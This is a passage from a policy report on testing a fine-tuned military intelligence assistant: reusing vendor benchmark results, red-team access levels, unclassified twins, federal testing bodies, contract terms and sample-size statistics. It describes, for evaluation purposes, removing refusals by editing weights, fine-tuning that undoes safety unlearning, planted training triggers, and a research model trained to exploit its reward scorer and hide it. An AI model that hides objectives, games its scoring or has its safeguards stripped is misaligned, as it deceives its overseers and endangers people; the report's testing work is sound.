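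3. Go through the change record and ask of each entry whether it could alter this score. Mark the result void if the contractor set out to change the behavior that the test measures, or if the score depended on something the assistant no longer has, such as the vendor's filters. Treat an entry of "unknown" as a change.
4. Compare the test questions and the scoring rule with the claim. If they do not fit, mark the result void for that claim, or choose a narrower claim that they do fit.
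5. Ask how the vendor dealt with contamination and cheating. Without a satisfactory answer, the best possible mark is "usable after a spot check".
6. If no remaining difference could plausibly alter the score, mark the result usable. Otherwise, do a spot check.

A spot check repeats part of the vendor's test. The agency first runs a random sample of the questions on the public weights, which the contractor already has. If the score is well below the published one, the likely cause is a difference in settings or scoring, and the agency should resolve that difference before blaming the modification. It then runs the same questions on the assistant. If the score falls by more than a limit set in advance, the published result no longer counts for the assistant. The sample size depends on how small a drop the agency needs to detect.

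Rechecking one public test result does not show whether the others still hold. When FitzGerald and colleagues removed refusals from their military model, its score on a test of grade-school mathematics did not change significantly, but its score on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, fell by 13 percent in relative terms. An agency that had checked only mathematics would have concluded that the model was as reliable as before.

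The procedure is stricter with good results than with bad ones. If the public version does a task badly and nothing in the change record was likely to fix it, the agency can assume that the assistant does it badly too. If that assumption is wrong, analysts take an unnecessary precaution for a few weeks. Wrongly assuming that the assistant has kept a strength is more dangerous, because analysts may rely on an ability it no longer has.

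Many more published results would still apply to a lightly modified system. If ChatGPT Mil runs the same weights as the commercial product, for example, the agency could accept most of the commercial product's ability scores after checking the system prompt, tools and other settings. The analysts' assistant has new weights, so the agency can use few favorable results without a check.

### Five results from the vendor's report

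The table applies the procedure to five results from the vendor's report on the assistant's public version. The details are invented. The marks assume the vendor has since confirmed that it tested the March 3 release, although the change record still lists the tested version as unknown.

| Published result | Claim about the assistant | Relevant changes | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 percent correct on an open general-knowledge exam | It has kept its general knowledge | Fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | Usable after a spot check |
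| Finds a planted fact in a long document 97 percent of the time | It can find a detail in a long report | Fine-tuning, 8-bit weights, lower input limit | Usable after a spot check |
| Complies with 2 percent of harmful requests | It refuses to help make chemical and biological weapons | Refusal training, new filters, fine-tuning, 8-bit weights | Void |
| Cheats in 4 percent of agent runs | It does not take shortcuts | No web search or code execution, new system prompt, fine-tuning | Void |
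| Serious errors in 18 percent of translations from informal Arabic | Analysts should not rely on its Arabic translations | None likely to improve Arabic | Usable |

The general-knowledge exam is the easiest case. Compression to 8 bits usually reduces general ability only slightly, and the questions are public, so the agency can test the deployed system on a few hundred of them in an afternoon. A good result would support only the claim in the table and would not show that the assistant can weigh two contradictory intelligence reports.

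The long-document result needs more care because at least one common 8-bit method lowers accuracy on long inputs, and the vendor's 97 percent may be an average over documents longer than the assistant accepts. The agency should ask the vendor for the scores at each length and check the lengths analysts will use.

The 2 percent figure is not reliable evidence about the deployed system, because the contractor deliberately changed the refusals and replaced the filters. Officials will probably be most tempted to keep this figure, since it is the only one in the report about the most dangerous requests. The agency also cannot assume that changing military refusals leaves other refusals unchanged. FitzGerald and colleagues used a tool that compares a model's average internal signals for harmful and harmless prompts, then removes the difference from the weights. The prompts had nothing to do with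 the military, yet military refusals fell sharply. The resulting model refused 57 percent of the general harmful prompts and 29 percent of the veterans' queries. Refusals on different subjects seem to depend partly on the same features of the weights, but the rate for one subject is a poor estimate of the rate for another.

The cheating result no longer counts because most of the shortcuts the vendor tested for are impossible for an assistant that can only search a library. The assistant could still cheat in other ways, such as citing a document it never retrieved, but the vendor did not test for that.

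The Arabic result still counts as a warning, because the contractor's training data consists of reports with summaries and probably did little to improve translation from informal Arabic. Analysts can keep sending informal Arabic to a human translator until someone tests the assistant on it.

When a result is marked void, the agency can often still reuse its questions and scoring rule, if the vendor will share them, and run the whole test again on the assistant.

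### Open tests in place of restricted ones

The most relevant test questions for the assistant will come from classified reports, so the agency can't show them to the vendor or to most outside testers. An open test could replace a test built from those questions if scores on the open test predicted scores on the restricted one.

FitzGerald and colleagues looked for such a substitute for their 221 veteran-written queries, which they keep private. For their first synthetic set, an AI model wrote 1,047 questions in 62 categories, such as drone swarm coordination. For the second, three AI models wrote variations on the veterans' queries, and the team kept the 1,500 that the models rated best. The team then calculated the correlation between 34 models' scores on each synthetic set and their scores on the veterans' set, where 1 would mean that the scores lie on a straight line. The correlation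 was at least 0.6 for the first set, apart from one minor category, and above 0.9 for the second.

The better substitute is also harder to share, because a variation on a restricted question reveals much of the original. The company released only the first set to the public. That set contains invented terms and unanswerable questions, including one about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without identifying the carrier. If the agency wrote variations on classified questions, they would probably be classified too.

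Even a correlation above 0.9 leaves room for large errors. If s is the standard deviation of the models' scores on the restricted test and r is the correlation, the typical error of a prediction is about

error = s × √(1 − r²)

The published results give s = 21.6 points for the share of the veterans' queries that each model answered, and r = 0.93 for the second synthetic set. The typical error is then 21.6 × 0.37, or about 8 points. If the correlation were 0.6, the typical error would be about 17 points.

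Individual models can be much further off. Cohere's Command R+ answered 69.3 percent of the second synthetic set. A straight line fitted to all the models' results would predict about 43 percent on the veterans' queries, but it answered 17.5 percent. Correlation also doesn't show whether one set is harder for every model. The average model answered 52 percent of the synthetic questions but only 29 percent of the veterans', so a buyer who relied on the synthetic score would expect far fewer refusals than soldiers would get.

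Predictions for a modified model are even riskier. Most of the correlation comes from differences between models, which answered from 1.5 to 69.5 percent of the veterans' queries, so the open and restricted scores may not move together when a contractor changes a single model. For instance, training on the open questions could raise the open score without changing the restricted one, much as Anthropic's test-like training improved test results but not audit results.

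The study includes one such case, EdgeRunner 20B. After the company removed its refusals, the model answered more of the veterans' queries than any other model but came third on the second synthetic set. The straight line predicts that it would answer about 54 percent of the veterans' queries, but it answered 69.5 percent, an error twice the typical size. Still, removing refusals raised its answer rate by 60 points on the synthetic set, close to the 67-point rise on the veterans' queries. An open test may therefore show that a modification had a large effect even if it gives the wrong final rate.

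The agency can find out how far to trust an open test set by running it and the restricted set on the public weights, the fine-tuned 16-bit weights and the final 8-bit weights. If the open and restricted scores rise and fall together across these versions, the contractor can use the open set for routine checks during development. The agency should keep the restricted set for deciding whether to install the assistant.

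### Whether commercial tests can meet military standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) reject much of the vendors' evidence from the start. They argue that in traditional safety engineering, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable for a specific use, and engineers then show that the system stays below that limit. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. No legislature or regulator has set a comparable limit for AI, so companies have chosen their own tests and targets.

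The paper compares this with aviation, where regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements for its type rather than using a general test for all vehicles. By the same reasoning, a model's score on puzzles or general tasks cannot show that it is fit for intelligence gathering or target acquisition. The paper argues that red-team exercises have a similar weakness because they look for harmful outputs without defining the setting in which harm would occur.

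The paper also gives a table of *safety integrity levels*, which engineers use to state how reliably a protective system must work. At the lowest level, the system may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, at most 0.01 percent. If the trained refusals and filters are the protective system, the vendor's 2 percent compliance rate puts them at the lowest level, even before the contractor's changes. The comparison is rough, because red teams choose requests that are likely to succeed, and ordinary users would probably succeed less often. Still, a figure that looks good in a vendor's report can be far from what engineers expect of critical equipment.

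Khlaaf has applied the argument to the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*, she said that the published results for the companies' models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems, and that proper testing usually takes much longer than the contracts allowed. In another statement, she said generative AI's outputs are often only 50 percent accurate. That figure needs the same scrutiny as a vendor's score because it covers the whole technology, while accuracy depends on the model, the task and the scoring rule.

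The main reason to reuse public test results is to save time. An agency that ignored them would have to test each new model from scratch, and could not come close to meeting the department's 30-day target. It would also have its few cleared testers work on questions that others have already answered. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to break 26 models' safeguards. No intelligence agency could organize anything similar on a classified network. The department's rules allow testers to reuse earlier data if they review the effect of later changes.

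Aviation practice also supports reuse, up to a point. When a company modifies a certified aircraft, US regulators can approve the change with a supplemental certificate, without requiring the applicant to prove the whole design again. This works because engineers can usually trace which parts of the aircraft a modification affects. For example, new seats do not alter the engines. Fine-tuning changes weights that contribute to every answer, so nobody can be as confident about which of a model's behaviors stayed the same. Most of the favorable results for the assistant therefore need at least a spot check.

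Khlaaf and Myers West are right that general scores cannot justify approving a system for a military mission. The assistant could pass every spot check in the table and still produce misleading intelligence summaries. Their argument is a weaker reason to discard the published evidence altogether, because a known fault in the public version is a useful warning and a confirmed ability score lets testers focus on harder questions. They use public findings this way themselves when they cite commercial models' poor accuracy in Arabic to criticize the Israeli military for translating intercepted communications with such models.

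How much published evidence the agency should accept also depends on the harm a mistake could do. If an analyst checks an assistant's summaries against the original reports, a confirmed score on an open exam may be enough evidence of its general knowledge. But the vendor's report now provides no usable evidence on whether the assistant refuses requests about chemical and biological weapons, so the agency cannot rely on it for that, even under a tight deadline.

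## Getting red teams and outside testers access

Someone has to test the analysts' assistant itself, especially its refusals on chemical and biological weapons, but most people who are good at breaking language models have no security clearance. The agency has to decide who will test it and how much of the system they can access.

### Choosing the testers

The vendor's cleared staff can usually start soonest. They know how the company trained the public version and can often trace a fault to its cause. But they are less likely to notice that a summary has confused two air-defense units, and their employer benefits from a good result. The agency can reduce that conflict of interest by having them explain and repair faults that other people find.

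Military testers already have clearances and know what analysts need, so they are the best people to look for errors in the assistant's summaries. The department's rules also give them formal duties. But few of them have much practice in attacking language models, and a program may have to wait for the ones who do.

Other government bodies have knowledge that outsiders may not legally hold. A chemist at a national laboratory can tell whether an answer about a nerve agent would work, while an ordinary red teamer knows only that it sounds dangerous. The agency would need an agreement with the laboratory and time in its schedule. It may also need extra permissions, because nuclear weapons design information has its own law and clearances.

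Independent firms test many companies' models, so they often recognize a fault faster than people who know only one. Clearances are the main obstacle. An American firm cannot apply for one on its own, because a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Investigators also check its owners for foreign influence, and each employee needs a personal clearance. At the top secret level this often takes many months, so a firm that starts without clearances cannot help a program with a 30-day target. Some firms also earn money from the vendors whose models they assess.

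Federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, work mainly for the government and are a possible compromise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes them as outside assessors for the government's tests of new models. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not rely on developers' money because their agreements restrict outside work. These traits would also suit them to testing the assistant. But several depend on Defense Department funding, so they are more independent of the vendor than of the buyer.

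No single group can cover everything the agency needs to know. Military testers could examine the summaries, government chemists and biologists could examine the refusals, and an independent firm could look for new attacks on an unclassified copy.

### Four levels of access

Testers with *query access* can only send questions and read the answers. *Logs* also show them what happened in between, such as which passages the search program retrieved and what each filter decided. Some models write out their *reasoning*, intermediate text that comes before the answer. Testers can also get a copy of the system with its filters switched off, or the model's weights. The times in the table are rough estimates for a system like the assistant and assume the testers already have their clearances.

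| Access | Faults it can reveal | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Wrong summaries, mistaken refusals, jailbreaks that work | An account on the classified network. Days to weeks |
| Logs and reasoning | Whether the model, the library or a filter caused a fault. Invented citations and other cheating | Testers see classified passages and perhaps other users' questions, so they need permission for more material. Days to weeks |
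| A copy without filters | Weak trained refusals that the filters had hidden | A separate server and strict handling of dangerous answers. About a week to set up |
| The weights | Suppressed abilities, planted triggers, the worst attacks | Exposure of the vendor's trade secrets, weights that may be classified, and more powerful chips. Weeks to months |

Even query access to the assistant requires a clearance for the network. A tester who asks a harmless question about a port may get back passages from secret reports.

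Reasoning text helps testers spot when a model reached the right answer by a shortcut, but the text can leave out what determined the answer. Testers should therefore compare the text with the logs of what the system did.

A copy without filters is important because a filter can hide a weak model. If the model complies with a share c of harmful requests and the filters stop a share f of them, the rate that users see is roughly

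visible rate = c × (1 − f)

The vendor's 2 percent could come from a model that complies with 10 percent of requests behind filters that stop 80 percent, or from one that complies with 40 percent behind filters that stop 95 percent. If the government's replacement filters stop only half, the first system would comply with 5 percent of requests and the second with 20 percent. The formula assumes that the filters and the model fail independently, but a disguised request may get past both, which would make the visible rate higher than the formula predicts.

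### What query-only tests miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send questions to a system. Testers limited to questions can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, cannot examine the system's parts separately, and learn little about why a fault occurs. With the weights, they can use software to calculate how each small change to a question would affect the probability of a harmful answer, and so search for attacks systematically. They can also fine-tune the model briefly to see whether an ability that seemed absent comes back. The paper recommends giving auditors documents and training data too. The agency's change record supplies some of these, but not the training examples for the new refusal policy.

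Later experiments support the argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, and the experiment does not show how much the weights and the data each helped. Still, an insider who planted bad examples in the assistant's training set would create a similar problem, and the agency has a better chance of finding it if testers can search the 40,000 reports.

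In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Fine-tuning undid even the best of these methods within sixteen steps. They also found that attacks on the weights gave a conservative estimate of how well new query attacks would work. A model can thus pass every query test and still contain the knowledge, which would matter if a contractor fine-tuned the assistant again.

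Giving every tester the weights is open to reasonable objections. An analyst who misuses the assistant can only type questions, so an attack that uses the weights may exaggerate the danger from that analyst. Each extra copy of the weights could also be stolen. Queries and logs are probably enough to test the quality of summaries. Access to the weights is worth the trouble for testing refusals on chemical and biological weapons and for finding planted triggers, because failures in these areas are rare, serious and hard to find by asking questions.

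### Testing an unclassified twin

A *twin* is an unclassified copy that resembles the defense version as closely as security rules allow. To build one for the assistant, the contractor would fine-tune the same public release on 40,000 open reports, such as news summaries rewritten in the format of intelligence reports. It would then apply the same refusal training and compression settings, add the system prompt with sensitive details removed, and connect a library of open documents. The twin should also have the same filters if security rules allow it.

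Outside testers can then have every level of access without a clearance. The agency could even run a public contest like Gray Swan's.

Cleared staff then repeat some of the attacks on the real assistant. They should choose attacks that failed on the twin as well as attacks that worked, because the real system may have weaknesses that the twin lacks. If r is the share of attacks that worked on the twin, a the share of those that also work on the assistant, and b the share of the failed attacks that work on the assistant, then

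estimated rate for the assistant = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose 10 percent of the attacks worked on the twin. In the spot check, 90 percent of those also work on the assistant, as do 5 percent of the attacks that failed on the twin. The estimated success rate on the assistant is 9 percent plus 4.5 percent, or 13.5 percent. An agency that repeated only the successful attacks would have missed the 4.5 percent, a third of the total.

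*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), a memo from the safety lab Apollo Research, recommends a similar order for operational testing. Testing would start with unclassified information, few permissions and little potential for harm, then move gradually to higher-stakes settings. Testers would send any worrying behavior back to developmental testing for closer study. For the assistant, this would mean fixing the faults in the twin before connecting the real system to 1.2 million classified documents.

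Testing a twin cannot show what the assistant learned from the classified reports. If someone had planted a trigger in those reports, the twin would not have it. Fine-tuning on different text may also weaken the twin's refusals more or less than the assistant's. The agency pays for a second training run and a second server.

Attacks on the twin may become secret. If a certain phrase gets past the twin's refusals, it will probably work on the assistant too, and a security officer could reasonably want to classify it. The agency should decide how to handle such findings before testing starts. Otherwise outside testers may no longer be able to discuss their own work.

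### Cleared testers with sanitized findings

When a test requires the deployed system, testers with security clearances can examine it and publish a shortened report. They first write a full classified report that includes every prompt and answer. A classification officer then reviews the shortened version, which leaves out the attack methods, sources and mission details.

The short version is useful only if it contains enough detail to interpret the result. For example, it could say, "Testers with query access followed the agreed plan for two weeks, and 3 of 200 requests about chemical weapons succeeded on the version with this hash." The hash identifies the version without disclosing its contents. A statement like "The assistant proved robust" would not help other agencies that are considering the same system. The short version should also say which faults the contractor has fixed and which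 findings the agency has withheld.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the organization under scrutiny controls what is released. An official who dislikes a result can often find a security reason to remove it. Agreeing on the summary's format in advance makes selective deletion easier to notice, because it would leave a visible gap. The agency can also give the full report to a second cleared body that has no part in the purchase, such as an inspector general's office.

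### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a public safeguard from classified knowledge. NNSA staff first tested Claude in a top secret environment. In August 2025 Anthropic published *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, which describes a classifier, a small program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones.

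The NNSA could not give Anthropic weapons secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations. Instead, the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons work from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so engineers without clearances could use it. Anthropic then generated artificial conversations to test the classifier, and the NNSA checked the results.

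In preliminary tests on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Overall it was right about 96 percent of the time. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, a far higher share than in real traffic. If there were 300 prompts, only about 75 would have been harmless. With no errors in 75 attempts, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 4 percent:

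upper limit ≈ 3 / 75 = 0.04

On a service with millions of users, a rate like that would flag a huge number of students and journalists. Anthropic found false alarms in real use, including some when events in the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons. It dealt with them by reviewing summaries of related conversations together.

The method shows that specialists can turn secret knowledge into a tool that people without clearances can build and use. But the classifier works on Anthropic's own traffic and is separate from the model's weights. If the assistant's public version had come from Anthropic, the contractor would have lost this protection when it replaced the vendor's filters. The agency should therefore ask the NNSA for the warning signs and test the government filters against them. An intelligence agency should be able to get them more easily than a company could.

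### Hardware that hides each side's secrets

When a vendor will not show testers the model's weights and the testers will not show the vendor their questions, the two sides can run the test on chips with a trusted execution environment, the protected area described earlier, so that neither sees the other's material.

1. Both sides read and approve a small program that will run the questions, score the answers and release only the totals.
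2. The chip loads the program into its protected area and signs a hash of it.
3. Each side checks the signature, then sends its encrypted material together with a key that only this program can use.
4. The chip decrypts the weights and the questions inside the protected area and runs the test.
5. Both sides receive the total score and a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the weights and the questions.

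Cai and colleagues measured a small slowdown, so the main limits come from what the method hides. Red teamers usually read an answer and adapt their next question, but with this method nobody may read the answers. It therefore suits automatically scored benchmarks better than open-ended attacks. Repeated runs can also leak secrets. If a tester removes one question and reruns the test, the difference between the two totals shows how the model answered that question. The two sides can prevent this by limiting the number of runs.

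Encrypting material does not change its classification, so test questions drawn from secret reports must still stay on an approved secret network, even if nobody there can read them. The hardware can let a vendor and a tester work together without trusting each other, but it does not replace clearances. It would be most useful for a model like ChatGPT in OpenAI's classified cloud, where the vendor keeps the weights. The agency with the analysts' assistant already has the weights, and it can keep its questions from the vendor by running the tests itself.

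### The federal testing center

The main civilian body for testing AI models in the United States is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before taking its current name.

The center depends on voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them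 on unreleased models.

Developers often give the center models with fewer safeguards or none, the third level of access in the table. Experts from other parts of government can take part through a working group called TRAINS, and the agreements support tests in classified environments. All four companies that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 now have such an agreement, so in principle the center could test a defense version.

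There is no public sign that it has done so. The May announcement concerns commercial systems and does not mention military versions. NIST's page on the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also directs the center to work with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. An agency could use that provision to ask for help with the assistant, but the provision does not oblige anyone to help.

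The center is also small. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

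Critics told AP that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Neither effect has been shown yet. The White House also directs the Pentagon, so a center that reports to the White House is less independent of a defense buyer than one in the Commerce Department with its own permanent director.

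The center now publishes less of its work. In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked that it be allowed to publish as much as possible. AP also said publication had stopped. Yet the center's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the first report of the order. One explanation is that the order mainly covers findings about American models, the findings a US defense buyer needs most.

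### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, provides a second route to official testing. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A voluntary framework lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license for new models.

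*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. Officials have not published it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The text was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

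Only part of the arrangement is voluntary. A developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot opt out of having the NSA judge it, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and may never learn the result. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, goes further, calling the framework voluntary in name only. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The think tank opposes the administration, but OpenAI confirmed the request. The government clearly has more influence over developers than the order's wording suggests.

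So far it has used that influence on the release of public models. The framework's access period ends before a model reaches ordinary customers, and contractors usually modify a model after that. Its tests cover only hacking, so a good result for the assistant's public version would not be evidence about chemical weapons or the accuracy of summaries. Fine-tuning could change the hacking result as well. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the White House has told developers the program excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A contractor that built an assistant from one of those would have no result from the program.

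Of the official testers of AI models, the NSA is probably the closest to defense versions. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said it wants access to "all the models". Defense One noted that access could mean using a company's service, installing a version inside a government environment or testing the security of classified networks. The New York Times reported that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks. The agency is therefore a customer as well as a tester. It has not said whether it would test another agency's model.

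A test schedule that depends on a vendor's service can fail for reasons unrelated to the tests. During the export control dispute, even parts of the NSA could not use Mythos 5 until the administration lifted the restrictions.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centers assess the models and cleared agencies keep the final decision. This would take time and money, but the agency buying the assistant runs the same risk of uncaught mistakes on a smaller scale if its program office writes the tests, runs them and judges the results.

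### Britain's access

Much of the value of UK AISI, the British testing institute, comes from seeing American models before release. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute in advance, but has since dropped that request, according to a Telegraph report that The Straits Times relayed in October in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the companies did not immediately comment.

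The change restores early access to public models, but it doesn't give the institute access to a version trained on American classified reports. The United States would have to agree separately to share that version with Britain. The British armed forces could have more control over a model that a contractor modified for them. The Ministry of Defence could name the institute as a tester in its own contract if the American vendor's license allowed it.

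The table shows which official testers can reach a defense version, as far as public documents reveal.

| Tester | Public models | Defense versions |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes, before and after release | Its agreements and mandate leave room for it. No public example |
| NSA | Yes, for hacking ability | It uses modern models itself. No public evidence that it tests other agencies' versions |
| Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days of access before release | Apparently not, though the text is secret |
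| UK AISI | Yes, including before release | No public example |
| NNSA | Yes, on nuclear questions | Possible by agreement, since it has tested a model in a top secret environment |
| Military test agencies | Only as part of a system they are testing | Yes, when the purchasing route requires it |

### Writing access into the contract

No civilian body will automatically test the assistant, so the agency has to secure access for its testers in the contract. The best time to negotiate that access is before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale.

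According to OpenAI's published account of its classified agreement, the company has access that lets it notice and correct a failing filter. But the terms don't give anyone else access to the logs or the unfiltered model, so an agency that wants independent testing has to ask for it separately. OpenAI's refusal to supply "guardrails off" models need not prevent such testing. Vendors often give the federal center models with reduced safeguards, so a contract can allow such a copy for testing and forbid its use in operations.

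Pistillo and Stix propose giving a company a production award only if its prototype meets conditions that include test results. Defense prototype agreements already contain such conditions, called success metrics, and their memo recommends adding test results to them. The test plan would state the expected results beforehand, and officials would compare the actual results with them. Almost every term of a prototype agreement is negotiable, so the department could do this without new rules. Apollo Research carries out tests of this kind and would benefit from more demand for them, but the incentive makes sense because a company has much less reason to fix a fault once it has received the production award.

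The agency should write contract conditions that specify the categories of request, the highest acceptable failure rate and who will do the scoring, without revealing the test questions. If the conditions require only that the model be "safe", the two sides will argue about what that means.

For the analysts' assistant, the contract could include these terms:

1. The agency may choose its own testers, and the vendor may object only to a competitor or a proven security risk.
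2. Testers get query access by the same route as the analysts, full logs, a copy without filters, and both the 16-bit and the 8-bit weights on the agency's computers.
3. Access begins 60 days before the decision to install the assistant, and again after every change to the weights, prompt or filters.
4. Testers may try to defeat the safeguards, even if the vendor's usual terms forbid it, and the vendor may not suspend their accounts for doing so.
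5. The contractor and the vendor receive the findings in time to repair faults, but cannot block their release to other cleared agencies.
6. The contractor gets the production award only if the assistant meets the agreed limits on the version that the agency will install.
7. If the vendor or the government ends the relationship, the agency keeps the tested version and the logs long enough to compare them with the replacement.

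The agency's contract is with the contractor, but the vendor owns the public model. The contractor cannot grant rights that its own license does not give it, so it must first get the vendor to agree to these terms. An agency that overlooks this may not learn until testing begins that the license prohibits access to the weights.

A vendor may agree to everything except giving outsiders access to the weights. The agency could then have the vendor's cleared staff run the weight-based tests while a government specialist chooses the attacks and watches the results. This would be slower, and the specialist would still depend on the vendor's tools. If the vendor refuses even this, the agency should record, for the official who approves the assistant, that no one has checked for planted triggers or suppressed abilities except by querying the model.

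## Comparing the two versions: test design and sample sizes

A spot check, like a full re-test, uses the same questions for the public version and the analysts' assistant. The comparison is worth running in two ways. The first runs both sets of weights on the same server program with the same prompt and settings, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning, the refusal training or the compression. The second runs the assistant as installed, with its filters and library, to show what analysts will get.

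A faulty server program can badly distort the comparison. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B answered 17.7 percent of benchmark questions correctly, against 57.2 percent for the original. The researchers suspected a fault in the server program because the loss was much smaller when they spot-checked the same copy in other software.

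### The error bar on one score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the testers could have asked. The score would vary somewhat from sample to sample, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. It is √(p × (1 − p) / n), the square root in the margin formula used earlier for the laws-of-war scores. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the assistant answers 352 of 400 exam questions correctly, its score is 88 percent, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the interval runs from about 85 to 91 percent.

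NIST's *New Report*, which introduced guidance on benchmark statistics in February 2026, distinguishes two measures. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind, so its interval is wider. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The agency needs generalized accuracy because analysts will ask questions that are not in the test, and Miller's formula is suitable for this measure.

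The formula fails when a fault is rare. If the assistant refuses all 300 requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, the standard error comes out as zero, as though no further failure were possible. Testers can instead look for the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced this result. With a true rate p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives

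p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the 95 percent upper bound is about 1 percent. The 3/n shortcut used earlier for the nuclear classifier comes from this calculation. A bound of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials.

A rule of "no failures in 300" would also reject many good systems. One with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would fail at least once in 300 trials about 78 percent of the time. The agency can allow for this by running a longer test, since one failure in 473 trials, or two in 628, supports the same 1 percent limit. It has to choose the length beforehand, because testers who keep adding trials after each failure will eventually get a pass by luck.

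### Detecting a rise and ruling one out

Suppose that the public version complies with 1 percent of harmful requests and the agency wants to know if the assistant complies with 2 percent. *Power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. For 80 percent power, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction, the number of independent trials per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

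With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.02, this is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests per version. A test with 300 per version would miss the doubling more than four times out of five, and the testers would report no significant difference.

That phrase means only that the data did not prove a change. To approve the assistant, officials need evidence that it is not much worse, which takes a different test. A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the assistant is worse by at least a fixed margin M, and testers reject that assumption only if

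measured difference + 1.645 × standard error < M

The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test looks in one direction only, with a 5 percent risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin. If both versions truly fail 2 percent of the time and the margin is one point, the number of trials per version for 80 percent power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / M² = 6.18 × 0.0392 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,400

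In a test for differences, a small sample helps the contractor because a small sample rarely proves harm. In a non-inferiority test, however, a small sample has a large standard error, so the assistant will probably fail. This gives the contractor a reason to pay for more trials.

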